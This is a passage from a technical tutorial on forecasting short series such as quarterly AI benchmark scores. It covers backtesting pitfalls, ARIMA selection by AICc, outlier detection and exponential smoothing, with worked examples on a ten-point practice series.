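With so few errors to average, small adjustments can produce large apparent gains. Suppose that, after seeing the table of errors, a forecaster modifies drift to ignore any jump of more than 10 points and continue the earlier trend. The forecast for quarter 6 becomes 31 + 2 × 3.67 = 38.3, an error of 0.3 points. The MAE falls from 6.2 to 3.0, but the rule has worked only once, on the case that inspired it.

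Trying many variants has a similar effect even when none is designed around the outlier. If ten useless methods each had an independent 50 percent chance of beating persistence in each quarter, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one would beat it in five or more of the six quarters. The chance would be lower for real variants because they resemble one another, but a forecaster who reports only the winner hides the problem.

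The remedy is to choose settings at each origin using only the errors made before it. Ten quarters rarely provide enough errors to do this, so it is usually better to keep a method's default settings and report how many variants were tried. The methods should also be treated equally. Hewamalage and colleagues describe comparisons in which researchers trained only their own method to minimize absolute errors, then scored every method by the MAE.

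### Pooling series and choosing them

The most promising way to get more evidence is to run the same backtest on many series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos complain in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* that claims for new machine learning methods often rest on a few series, or only one. They compared methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition and held back the last 18 months of each, which gave 18,810 forecasts per method. The traditional statistical methods were more accurate than the machine learning methods at every horizon.

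If drift's advantage were the same everywhere, 15 series with six forecasts each would be enough to supply the 85 forecasts calculated above. But AI benchmarks are not independent, because one strong new model can raise the scores on all of them in the same quarter. If the average differences from any two series have correlation *r*, then *k* series give as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 series are equivalent to about three independent ones.

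Pooling also requires a scale-free measure, such as the MASE or the ratio of a method's MAE to that of persistence. Ratios should be averaged with the geometric mean. If a method halves the error on one series and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, which correctly shows no overall improvement, while the arithmetic mean is 1.25.

The choice of series can also change which method appears best. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They compared 13 methods, seven classical (including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and drift) and six based on neural networks. The test data were about 130,000 series from 13 standard datasets by their own count, though their table lists 14. They ranked the methods by a percentage error on subsets of the datasets, then looked for the subsets that made each method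 look best.

With three datasets, as is common in published work, 54 percent of the methods could come first on some selection of datasets, and 92 percent could reach the top three. With four datasets, the figures were 46 and 77 percent. Going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent, but 77 percent of the methods could still reach the top three. Two of the neural network methods, Informer and TCN, could come first on selections of five datasets, and TCN on six, although their ranks across individual datasets ranged from 1 to 13. Exponential smoothing tied with NHITS, a neural network method, for the best median rank and was steadier.

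Roque and colleagues searched for the most favorable subsets, so these percentages describe what a determined researcher could do, not how often published rankings are wrong. A researcher who chooses three datasets innocently can still end up with a misleading set. Someone testing forecasts of AI benchmarks can reduce the risk by setting a rule for inclusion in advance, such as every benchmark from one evaluator with at least ten quarterly values, and reporting the results for all of them, including those on which the preferred method lost.

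## Fitting ARIMA to the raw series

Persistence and drift, the two baselines, are also the two simplest ARIMA models, so fitting ARIMA to a short series is mainly a matter of checking whether the data justify a more complex model. In the practice series they do not. The outlier in quarter 5 causes the usual selection rule to reject even drift, although the scores plainly have a trend.

### The three parts of the model

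Three numbers, written (*p*, *d*, *q*), describe an ARIMA model. As Nau explains in *Slides on ARIMA models*, *p* is the number of autoregressive terms, *d* is the number of rounds of differencing, and *q* is the number of moving average terms.

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The autoregressive and moving-average parts of the model assume a stationary series, and a steadily rising score isn't stationary, though its quarterly changes may be. One round of differencing turns the ten scores of the practice series into nine changes, and a second round would give eight changes of changes.

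Autoregressive terms forecast the next change from recent changes. With a coefficient of 0.5, if the last change was 2 points above average, the forecast for the next change is 1 point above average. With a negative coefficient, the model forecasts a small rise or a fall after a large rise.

Moving average terms forecast the next change from recent forecast errors. Despite the name, they do not average past values. With a coefficient of −0.4, a forecast that was 5 points too low reduces the forecast of the next change by 2 points.

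The full equation, which the textbook notes *ARIMA models* also give, adds these parts together:

*y′*ₜ = *c* + φ₁*y′*ₜ₋₁ + … + φₚ*y′*ₜ₋ₚ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + … + θ_qεₜ₋_q + εₜ

Here *y′*ₜ is the differenced series, *c* is a constant, the φs are the autoregressive coefficients, the θs are the moving average coefficients, and εₜ is the random error in period *t*. Some authors write the θ terms with a minus sign, so the same coefficient can have opposite signs in different programs.

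ARIMA(0,1,0) has no φ or θ terms, which leaves *y′*ₜ = *c* + εₜ. If *c* is zero, the model forecasts no change, which is persistence. If the forecaster estimates *c* from the data, it equals the average change so far, and the model is drift. ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing.

### The fitting procedure

The forecaster has to choose *d* first, because differencing alters the data and the selection criterion can only compare models of the same data. Minitab's *Methods for Forecast with Best ARIMA Model* describes this order, with the user specifying *d* before the software tries the combinations of *p* and *q*. A common check is whether another round of differencing reduces the standard deviation. In the practice series, the standard deviation is 11.6 points for the scores, 7.8 for the changes and 14.4 for the changes of changes, so one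 round is enough.

The next step is to list candidate models. For a series this short, it is simpler to list every model with at most one φ or θ term, with and without a constant, than to follow the textbook suggestion of looking at autocorrelations, the correlations between a series and earlier values of itself. The changes in the practice series have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.50, which means that a high change tends to come before a low one. But nine unrelated values would give a lag-1 autocorrelation between about −0.65 and 0.65 in 95 percent of cases, so −0.50 is weak evidence of a pattern.

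A program then estimates each candidate's coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. *Estimation and order selection* notes that for ARIMA models the method is very similar to minimizing the sum of squared errors.

A model with more parameters will always fit past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the forecaster needs a criterion that charges for parameters. The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) is

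AICc = −2 ln *L* + 2*K* + 2*K*(*K* + 1) / (*n* − *K* − 1)

where *L* is the maximized likelihood, *n* is the number of differenced values, and *K* is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the errors. The model with the lowest AICc wins. Brockwell and Davis (1991), in *Model Building and Forecasting with ARIMA Processes*, make it their prime criterion for choosing *p* and *q*. The results for the practice series are as follows.

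| Model | *K* | −2 ln *L* | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0), persistence | 1 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| (0,1,0) with constant, drift | 2 | 61.4 | 67.4 |
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 62.8 | 68.8 |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | 62.9 | 68.9 |
| (1,1,0) with constant | 3 | 59.0 | 69.8 |
| (0,1,1) with constant | 3 | 56.5 | 67.3 |

Persistence ranks first, even though the score rose in eight of nine quarters. Its lead over drift is only 1.5, so drift has about half as much support from the data. The outlier causes this result, because an average gain of 3.6 points looks small enough to be chance next to changes of +19 and −12.

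The model with the highest likelihood, (0,1,1) with a constant, has an estimated θ of −1. This value cancels the differencing, so the model becomes a straight line through the scores with independent errors. Here the estimate of −1 comes from a single bad value, which produces a rise followed by an equal fall. Such an estimate usually suggests that the forecaster has differenced too often.

After choosing a model, the forecaster checks its residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values. They should look like independent draws from one roughly normal distribution. The model with drift leaves seven residuals smaller than 0.6 points and two of about 15.5 points with opposite signs. No normal distribution would plausibly produce this mixture, so the model's intervals cannot be right, whatever its AICc.

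For quarter 11, the persistence forecast is 52 percent and the drift forecast is 55.6 percent. The usual 95 percent interval for drift extends 1.96 standard deviations of the changes on either side, from 40.3 to 70.8 percent. The standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon, so four quarters ahead the interval runs from 36 to 97 percent, which includes almost any plausible score.

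### Why short series need simple models

The last term of the AICc is a correction for small samples, and with nine changes it rises steeply.

| *K* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, *n* = 9 | 0.6 | 2 | 4.8 | 10 | 20 | 42 |

ARIMA(2,1,1) with a constant has five parameters, so its −2 ln *L* would have to be 27.4 lower than persistence's to offset its larger correction and the usual penalty of 2 per parameter. With eight parameters, the correction formula divides by zero. On a long series, the correction is very small. *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* gives a textbook example, a six-parameter model of quarterly changes in US consumption, whose criterion is 342 with or without the correction.

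A forecast from quarter 6 shows why AICc's large penalty for extra parameters is justified. The five changes up to that point are 4, 3, 4, 19 and −12. Fitting ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant to them gives a φ of about −0.79, because the one large rise came before the one large fall. The model therefore forecasts another large rise, to about 57 in quarter 7, but the actual score is 42. AICc prevents this mistake because its correction for three parameters and five changes is 24.

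This calculation is more useful than rules of thumb about sample size. *Forecasting very short time series*, a section of Hyndman's textbook, rejects the minimum of 30 observations, as his blog does. It recommends the AICc for short series because the criterion approximates the error of one-step forecasts on new data without holding out observations. It also says that models with more than one or two parameters are likely to forecast such series poorly, which agrees with the automatic choices for the M-competition series described earlier.

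Seasonal models need even more data, because they also have to estimate a pattern within the year. In *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (2007), Hyndman and Kostenko calculate the minimum for regression, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. *Know your time series* gives their figures for seasonal exponential smoothing as nine quarters or 17 months, only five more than the number of seasons in a year. Hyndman and Kostenko warn that reaching the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates, that noisy data require more, and that published tables of sample sizes are too simple.

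The practice series technically passes with ten quarters, but a seasonal model would still be a mistake. Benchmark scores have no obvious reason to depend on the time of year, and *Know your time series* warns that with too little data, the risk of finding a false seasonal pattern is much higher than the risk of missing a real one.

### What one outlier does

Thomakos and colleagues (2022), in *ShoTS Forecasting*, observe that each data point matters much more when there are few of them. Replacing the 50 in quarter 5 of the practice series with 34.5, the midpoint of its neighbors, shows how much that point matters. The midpoint depends on quarter 6, so the replacement is valid only from that quarter on.

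| | As recorded | With 34.5 in quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation of changes | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| AICc of persistence | 65.8 | 51.1 |
| AICc of drift | 67.4 | 16.7 |
| Drift forecast for quarter 11 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 95 percent interval | 40.3–70.8 | 54.6–56.5 |

The drift forecast stays the same, because it depends only on the first and last scores. But the ranking of the two models reverses, and the interval becomes 17 times narrower.

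This matches the general finding that Chen and Liu (1993) describe. They cite Hillmer and Ledolter, who found that a single outlier has a large effect on forecast intervals but hardly affects point forecasts unless it is near the forecast origin. Chen and Liu distinguish the outlier's direct carry-over into the forecast from the bias it causes in the estimated parameters.

The autocorrelation of −0.50 also comes almost entirely from the outlier. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the sum of the products of neighboring deviations from the mean, divided by the sum of squared deviations. The changes of +19 and −12 contribute −240.2 of the numerator's total of −241.5. An isolated spike of any size pushes the lag-1 autocorrelation of the changes toward −0.5, because it adds a rise and an equal fall.

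Neither interval is satisfactory. The wide one is calculated as if a 15-point swing were normal in every quarter, and the narrow one as if no such swing will happen again. One score in ten was 15 points off, so a 95 percent interval less than 2 points wide is too narrow, and is better read as a forecast for a quarter without an outlier. Both intervals also ignore the uncertainty in the estimated drift and standard deviation. Allowing for this with a *t* distribution widens the margins from 15.2 to 18.9 points and from 0.9 to 1.1 points.

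Rounding can also mislead model selection on the cleaned data. The changes mostly alternate between 4 and 3, as steady growth of 3.5 points would after rounding to whole numbers. This alternation gives ARIMA(1,1,0) with a constant a lower AICc (10.0) than drift (16.7). The two forecasts for quarter 11 differ by only half a point, so the harm is small, but forecasters should not interpret the autoregressive coefficient.

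### Four types of outlier

Replacing a value by the midpoint of its neighbors makes sense only if the outlier was a one-off. Fox distinguished two types of outlier in 1972. An additive outlier changes only one observation, as a typing error would. An innovational outlier is an unusually large random error εₜ in the model, which the φ and θ terms carry into later values. For example, in a stationary series with a φ of 0.6, an innovational outlier of 10 points adds 6 points one period later and 3.6 the period after that.

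Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, add the level shift and the temporary change, and suggest that 70% of a temporary change carries over from each period to the next. They also show that the effect of an innovational outlier depends on the model. In an ARIMA(0,1,0) model, every random error stays in the series forever, so an innovational outlier is the same as a level shift. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, an innovational outlier shifts the series by one amount in the first period and by a different, permanent amount from the next period on.

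The table below shows how each type of outlier affects a series that follows drift. Each cell lists the effects in the quarter when the outlier occurs and in the next three quarters, where ω is the size of the outlier.

| Type | Effect on the scores | Effect on the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | ω, 0, 0, 0 | ω, −ω, 0, 0 |
| Temporary change | ω, 0.7ω, 0.49ω, 0.34ω | ω, −0.3ω, −0.21ω, −0.15ω |
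| Level shift or innovational | ω, ω, ω, ω | ω, 0, 0, 0 |

### Detecting and correcting outliers

A forecaster needs good parameter estimates to recognize outliers, but outliers distort those estimates. Tsay (1986), in *Time Series Model Specification in the Presence of Outliers*, handles this circularity with an iterative procedure that identifies outliers, removes their effects and then specifies a tentative model. Chen and Liu developed a longer, three-stage version, which López-de-Lacalle's R package, *Detection of Outliers in Time Series*, makes available as free software.

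1. Fit the model and calculate the residuals. For each period and each type of outlier, estimate ω and divide it by its standard error. If the largest of these statistics exceeds a critical value, remove that outlier's effect and look for another. When no more turn up, fit the model again to the adjusted data and repeat.
2. Estimate the effects of all the candidates together in one regression, drop the weakest if it is below the critical value, and repeat until all those left are significant. Remove their effects, refit the model, and continue until the estimates settle.
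3. Go back to the original data with the improved parameters and search for outliers once more.

Estimating the effects together matters because neighboring outliers distort each other's estimates. A large outlier can also inflate the standard deviation and hide a smaller one, a problem Chen and Liu call masking.

In the practice series, stage 1 starts from drift. An additive outlier adds ω to one change and subtracts it from the next, so the best estimate of ω is half the difference between the two changes, (19 + 12) / 2 = 15.5. Subtracting this from 50 gives 34.5, the midpoint of the two neighboring values.

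Judging whether 15.5 is large requires the standard deviation of ordinary residuals. Chen and Liu consider three ways to keep outliers from inflating it. One is to take the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the residuals from their own median, and multiply it by 1.483. This gives 1.48 points for the practice series, and the test statistics for an outlier in quarter 5 are as follows.

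| Type | Estimated ω | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Temporary change | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| Level shift or innovational | 15.4 | 10.4 |

Chen and Liu recommend a critical value between 2.5 and 2.9 for series shorter than about 100 observations. All three statistics are far above this range, and the one for the additive outlier is the highest. Once the procedure removes that outlier, it finds no others.

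However, whether the procedure finds the outlier depends on how the forecaster estimates the standard deviation. With the ordinary estimate of 7.8 points, the statistic for the additive outlier is only 2.8, so the procedure finds the outlier with a critical value of 2.5 and misses it with 2.9. Another of Chen and Liu's methods drops the largest 5 percent of residuals, but it would drop none here because there are only nine. The median method also fails at the end of quarter 4, when the changes are 4, 3 and 4, because the median distance from the median is zero and the statistics divide by it. The same happens in a record series when more than half of the changes are zero.

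Chen and Liu's simulations used only longer series than these. They studied how the test statistics behave with 50 to 1,000 observations and tested the whole procedure on series of 100. With critical values of 2.75 and 3.0, it typically found 50 to 60 percent of outliers three standard deviations in size and 85 to 99 percent of those four or five in size, averaging less than one false alarm per series. Lowering the critical value to 2.25 raised the false alarms to four or five per series for most types of outlier. The procedure did worst with level shifts in one stationary model, where missing the shift could give the estimated coefficient the wrong sign.

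The procedure also assumes normally distributed errors. When Chen and Liu tried exponentially distributed errors, which occasionally produce very high values, the procedure found the extreme values but could not distinguish outliers from ordinary values of that distribution. Large jumps may likewise be normal in benchmark records and incident counts, and removing them would then make the forecast interval understate the risk of future jumps.

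Leaving a type of outlier out of the search can also mislead. Chen and Liu analyzed the monthly sales of US variety stores from 1967 to 1979, a series with a visible drop in 1976. When they allowed only additive and innovational outliers, the procedure found six, including three in consecutive months from April 1976. When they allowed all four types, it found three, one of them a level shift that covered those three months. The standard deviation of the errors fell by about 10 percent.

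### Outliers at the forecast origin

All four outlier types have the same effect on the change in the quarter when they occur and differ only in later quarters. Chen and Liu show that when the outlier is the last observation, its estimated size and test statistic are the same for every type, because each estimate of the size, ω, is the last residual. The likelihood is also the same, so the AICc and other likelihood-based criteria can't be used to distinguish the types.

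One more observation can show whether the jump in quarter 5 was a level shift or an additive outlier. If the score in quarter 6 had been about 54, the changes in quarters 5 and 6 would have been +19 and +4, which would point to a level shift. The actual score of 38 makes them +19 and −12, which points to an additive outlier. A forecast made at the end of quarter 5 cannot use this information.

IMSL's *ts_outlier_identification* labels an outlier in the last observation "unable to identify" and assumes it is innovational, which for a drift model means a permanent shift. At the end of quarter 5, this rule keeps the 50 as the starting point and estimates the drift from only the first three changes, which average 3.67. The forecast for quarter 6 is 53.7, which is 15.7 points too high. The plain drift forecast is 19.5 points too high, and the persistence forecast is 12 points too high.

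The backtest from quarters 4 to 9 combines these effects and chooses the model again at every origin, as a fair test requires. At quarter 4, persistence is the only candidate because there are only three changes, which leaves the AICc undefined for any model with two parameters. At each later origin, persistence has the lowest AICc of the six models. For comparison, the table includes a drift model regardless of its AICc, with and without outlier correction. The corrected version uses the median method and IMSL's rule for the last observation, except at quarter 4, where the method fails and the data are left uncorrected.

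| Method | MAE | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA chosen by AICc (persistence) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) with constant (drift) | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Drift with outlier correction | 5.5 | 0.6 |

The correction's advantage over plain drift comes entirely from quarter 6, and a different rule for the last observation would have changed that result. From quarter 7 on, the corrected and uncorrected drift forecasts are the same, but the correction narrows the 95 percent intervals. They are 33 to 43 points wide without it and less than 2 points wide with it, and the narrower intervals still contain all four scores.

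Choosing the model by AICc gave worse forecasts than simply assuming a trend. We know from outside the data that developers work to raise benchmark scores, which is a good reason to include a constant when the data are not enough to tell whether one is needed. There is less reason to assume a trend in incident counts, so using the model with the lowest AICc may work better there.

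## Forecasting with exponential smoothing

The selection rule for ARIMA selected persistence for the practice series, so the forecast for quarter 6 was equal to the outlier in quarter 5. Exponential smoothing also gives weight to older scores, which reduces the effect of an outlier but can make the forecast lag behind a rising series.

### Simple exponential smoothing

The simplest version keeps a running estimate of the series' current height, called the level. Each new value pulls the level part of the way toward it:

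*ℓ*ₜ = *αy*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*ℓ*ₜ₋₁

Here *y*ₜ is the value in period *t*, *ℓ*ₜ is the level after that value, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. The forecast for every later period is the current level. Abrami, Aravkin and Kim (2017), in *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells*, also write the rule as a correction, in which the new forecast is the old one plus *α* times the latest error. With an *α* of 0.5, the last three values, newest first, have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

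Suppose that *α* is 0.5 for the practice series and the level starts at the first score, 20. The level rises to 22, 24.5 and 27.75 over the next three quarters. The forecast for quarter 5 is therefore 27.75, although the latest score is 31 and the scores have never fallen.

Simple exponential smoothing always lags behind a steady trend. If a series rises by *g* points every period, the forecast error settles at *g*/*α*, because the smoothed level keeps pace only once *α* times the error equals *g*. With growth of 3.5 points per period and an *α* of 0.5, the forecasts end up 7 points too low. A larger *α* reduces the lag but makes the forecasts more sensitive to outliers.

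The MAE over quarters 5 to 10 is 7.3 points, slightly better than persistence at 7.5. Much of the improvement comes from quarter 6, where the forecast of 38.9 is less than a point from the true score. That accuracy is a coincidence, because the lag lowered the level, the outlier raised it, and the two errors almost canceled out. The median absolute error is 5.5 points, worse than persistence at 4.0.

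### Holt's trend and the damped trend

Holt's linear trend method adds a second running estimate, *b*ₜ, for the growth per period. Abrami and colleagues give the recursions as

*ℓ*ₜ = *αy*ₜ + (1 − *α*)(*ℓ*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ₋₁)

*b*ₜ = *β*(*ℓ*ₜ − *ℓ*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − *β*)*b*ₜ₋₁

where *β* is the weight for the trend. The forecast *h* periods ahead is *ℓ*ₜ + *hb*ₜ, a straight line from the current level.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and Holt's method starts at quarter 1 with a level of 20 and a trend of 4. After quarter 4 the level is 31.1 and the trend is 3.7, both close to their true values. The score of 50 in quarter 5 is 15.2 points above the forecast of 34.8. The method adds half of that error to the forecast to get the new level, 42.4, and a quarter of it (*α* times *β*) to the trend, which roughly doubles to 7.5.

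The larger trend adds little error one quarter ahead, but the error grows with the horizon. The forecast for quarter 9 is 42.4 + 4 × 7.5, or about 72, but the actual score is 49. By quarter 13 the forecast is above 100 percent.

The damped trend limits this by shrinking the trend each period by a factor *φ* between 0 and 1. In the recursions, *φb*ₜ₋₁ replaces *b*ₜ₋₁, and the forecast becomes

*ŷ*ₜ₊ₕ = *ℓ*ₜ + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ)*b*ₜ

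The sum in brackets cannot exceed *φ*/(1 − *φ*), so the forecast levels off. With a *φ* of 0.8 and the same weights and starting values, the level after quarter 5 is 41.1 and the trend is 6.7. The forecast for quarter 9 is 56.9, and later forecasts never exceed 67.9.

| Forecast for quarter 9, made at quarter 5 | Score (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.0 | −1.0 |
| Simple smoothing | 38.9 | 10.1 |
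| Damped trend | 56.9 | −7.9 |
| Holt | 72.3 | −23.3 |
| Drift | 80.0 | −31.0 |

Persistence is the most accurate method here only by luck, because the outlier is about as high as four quarters of ordinary growth would have taken the score. The useful comparison is among the three methods that project a trend. Damping cuts Holt's error by about two-thirds, and drift does worst because it starts from the outlying 50.

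The errors one quarter ahead, again as actual minus forecast, are as follows.

| Quarter | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 22.2 | −0.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Holt | 15.2 | −11.9 | −6.5 | −3.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Damped trend | 17.8 | −8.5 | −2.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Holt's method needs about three quarters to recover from the outlier, then becomes nearly exact. The damped trend recovers faster, but by quarters 9 and 10 its forecasts are almost 3 points too low because damping shrinks the projected growth. Damping is appropriate for a benchmark score approaching 100 percent, where growth does slow, but may not be for one in the middle of its range.

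| Method | MAE | Median absolute error | Forecast for quarter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 7.5 | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| Simple smoothing | 7.3 | 5.5 | 48.9 |
| Holt | 6.3 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Drift | 6.2 | 0.6 | 55.6 |
| Damped trend | 5.8 | 2.8 | 52.4 |

No exponential smoothing method comes near drift's median error, because the outlier stops affecting drift's forecasts after one quarter, while its effect on the smoothing methods fades gradually. The damped trend's lead in the MAE is small and depends on a *φ* that was not estimated from the data. Simple smoothing looks the least suitable for a benchmark that is still improving, because its forecast for quarter 11 is 3 points below the latest score.

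### Weights and starting values

Software usually chooses the weights and starting values together by minimizing the squared one-step errors. Abrami and colleagues point out that this problem is not convex, so a search can stop at a solution that is not the best one, and the result depends on where the search starts.

On long series, the data can show clearly which weight is best. In *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs*, Bhathena, Fattahi and colleagues (2026) applied simple smoothing to network traffic at a cloud server, a series with several outliers. The mean squared error was 16.9 with a weight of 0.5, 9.9 with 0.2 and 25.7 with 0.05, because the high weight made the smoothed values follow the outliers and the low weight made them lag behind the series.

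With only ten points, the estimate of *α* is much less precise. If the level starts at the first score, the best *α* for the practice series is about 0.82, but the sum of squared errors is within 5 percent of its minimum for any *α* from 0.7 to 1. In a backtest that refits *α* at each origin, the best value at quarters 4 and 5 is exactly 1, which is persistence. It drops to about 0.8 after the fall in quarter 6 shows that following the 50 was a mistake. This procedure has an MAE of about 7.6, slightly worse than fixing *α* at 0.5.

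Starting values matter much more on a short series than on a long one. If the level starts at the first score, the weight of that score in the forecast after *n* values is (1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹. For the forecast of quarter 11, this is 0.2 percent with an *α* of 0.5 but 39 percent with an *α* of 0.1. The effect can persist even in a series of 2,000 points. In one of Bhathena and colleagues' series of processor use, the fitted *α* was so small that the first observation dominated the early forecasts, which lagged visibly.

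Holt's method is even more sensitive because it also needs a starting trend. The table below gives its MAE on the practice series for two starting trends, both with a starting level of 20.

| | Starting trend 4 | Starting trend 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Both weights 0.1 | 5.3 | 17.3 |

With weights of 0.5, the method corrects a bad starting trend before the test begins, but with weights of 0.1 it has still not corrected it by quarter 10, when the forecast is 34.9 and the actual score is 52. The MAE of 5.3 is lower than any in the earlier tables, but it comes from a starting trend that happened to be right and weights too small to change it much. Picking those settings after seeing the table would be tuning on the test quarters.

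An early outlier is especially harmful for the same reason. Abrami and colleagues show that each error carries forward into all the later ones. An outlier anywhere therefore affects the fitted weights and starting values, which determine the fit to the whole series. If the 50 had come in quarter 2, a starting trend taken from the first change would have been 30 points a quarter.

The starting values also count as parameters. Simple smoothing has three parameters (the weight, the starting level and the error variance), Holt's method has five and the damped trend method has six. With ten observations, the small-sample correction in the AICc, the selection criterion used for ARIMA, is 4, 15 and 28 for these methods. An automatic program will therefore rarely choose a damped trend for a series this short, even where damping would be sensible. Choosing between exponential smoothing and ARIMA requires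 a backtest, because their AICc values are not comparable when exponential smoothing models the scores and ARIMA models their changes, as it does here.

One solution is to fix the weights in advance. In *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy Monitoring*, Boyd and Tomé (2026) do this for radiation doses measured over a course of cancer treatment. They choose *α* by how fast the forecast should react, and re-estimate the starting level at each forecast origin from the data so far. They tested 95 and 99 percent prediction intervals for the total dose over the next 5 to 20 treatments on 340 dose series. The intervals contained the true total too rarely with the lowest weights, and coverage was generally above the stated level with weights of 0.4 or more.

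Using a low smoothing weight *α* means assuming that the level hardly moves. The variance of a simple smoothing forecast *h* periods ahead is *σ*²(1 + (*h* − 1)*α*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the one-step errors. The interval barely widens with the horizon when *α* is 0.1, but the variance doubles by the fifth period when *α* is 0.5. For a short series whose level may well shift, a weight near 0.5 is the more cautious choice for intervals, even if a lower one fits the past better.

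### The overlap with ARIMA

To see why simple exponential smoothing and ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant give the same forecasts, write *e*ₜ for the error of the forecast for period *t*. Simple smoothing then consists of two statements:

*y*ₜ = *ℓ*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

*ℓ*ₜ = *ℓ*ₜ₋₁ + *αe*ₜ

Subtracting the first equation for period *t* − 1 from the one for period *t* gives

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = (*ℓ*ₜ₋₁ − *ℓ*ₜ₋₂) + *e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁

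By the second equation, the change in the level is *αe*ₜ₋₁, so

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *e*ₜ − (1 − *α*)*e*ₜ₋₁

Simple exponential smoothing is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model whose moving average coefficient *θ* is −(1 − *α*). At quarter 5 of the practice series, the value is 50, the forecast error is 22.25 and *θ* is −0.5. The ARIMA forecast for quarter 6 is therefore 50 − 0.5 × 22.25 = 38.9, the same as the smoothed level.

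The same algebra turns Holt's method into ARIMA(0,2,2), with moving-average coefficients *α* + *αβ* − 2 and 1 − *α*, or −1.25 and 0.5 when both weights are 0.5. The damped trend becomes ARIMA(1,1,2), with *φ* as its autoregressive coefficient. The usual ARIMA steps would not select either model for the practice series. Differencing a second time raises the standard deviation, which rules out ARIMA(0,2,2), and the AICc penalizes ARIMA(1,1,2) too heavily for it to be chosen. Exponential smoothing therefore lets a forecaster use ARIMA models that ten points alone could not justify, with weights set by judgment.

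Only some exponential smoothing and ARIMA models are equivalent. ARIMA(1,0,0), which models the scores without differencing them, has no exponential smoothing counterpart, and versions of exponential smoothing in which errors multiply the level have no ARIMA counterpart. Even equivalent models need the same weights and starting values to produce the same forecasts. Two programs may handle the start of a series differently, so their forecasts of a ten-point series can differ.

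### Limiting the effect of outliers

Ordinary exponential smoothing adjusts its forecast in proportion to the latest error, so an error of 15 points moves the forecast 15 times as far as an error of 1 point. Robust versions limit the effect of large errors. *Robust forecasting with exponential and Holt–Winters smoothing* (Gelper, Fried and Croux, 2010) describes a method that cleans each new value before applying the usual recursion. If the value is too far from its forecast, the method moves it to the edge of an allowed range. The method also chooses the smoothing weights robustly, so that a few large errors do not determine them. The cleaning uses no future values, so it causes no leakage.

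In the practice series, Holt's largest error before quarter 5 is 1 point. With errors capped at twice that size, the score of 50 enters the recursion as 36.8, the trend rises only from 3.7 to 4.2, and the forecast for quarter 6 is 40.0 instead of 49.9. The cap helps because the jump was a one-off. If it had been a level shift, with later scores of 54, 57, 61, 64 and 68, the same cap would have kept the forecasts too low for the rest of the test. The table gives the MAE in each case.

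| | One-off jump (the practice series) | Level shift |
|---|---|---|
| Holt | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Holt with errors capped at 2 points | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The cap halves the error in one case and raises it by half in the other. Gelper and colleagues' method would adapt somewhat faster than this fixed cap because it updates its estimate of the usual error size as new data arrive. A simple safeguard is to lift the cap after two large errors in the same direction, since a one-off outlier produces an error in one direction and then one in the other.

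Gelper and colleagues report good forecasts in simulations with and without outliers, and when large errors were common or the model was wrong. *Computational aspects of robust Holt-Winters smoothing based on M-estimation* (Croux, Gelper and Fried, 2008) replaced an unstable robust recursion from 1992 with one that had smaller errors on average, and robust starting values reduced the errors further. Crevits and Croux (2017) extended the approach to damped trends and automatic model selection in an R package called robets. The advantage of these robust methods is clearest on simulated series with one-off outliers and less convincing on real series.

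When Abrami and colleagues tried the 2010 method on an artificial series with outliers, level shifts and uneven noise, their automatic search for weights and starting values failed, so they set the weights by hand. The forecasts then beat ordinary smoothing, but only after a settling-in period too long for a ten-point series. Their account is not neutral, because they were promoting a rival method that fits many overlapping windows at once with a loss less affected by large errors.

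Bhathena and colleagues go further and let the method discard outliers. Their model splits each observation into a smoothed value, an outlier and a remainder. It chooses the split that minimizes the sum of the squared remainders, the squared departures from the smoothing recursion, a small penalty on the size of the outliers and a fixed penalty for each point labeled an outlier. Each point may or may not be an outlier, so the number of combinations doubles with every observation. Most of the paper describes an algorithm that finds the best combination quickly. It solved problems of 1,000 observations in 54 seconds on average, while a leading commercial solver exceeded its one-hour limit on series longer than 500.

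They tested the method on three series of processor use with 2,000 points each and one of traffic speeds with 1,127. They chose the settings on the first half of each series and measured the mean squared error on the second half.

| Series | Simple smoothing | With outlier correction | Reduction | Points labeled as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | 0.0106 | 0.0068 | 36% | 2.8% |
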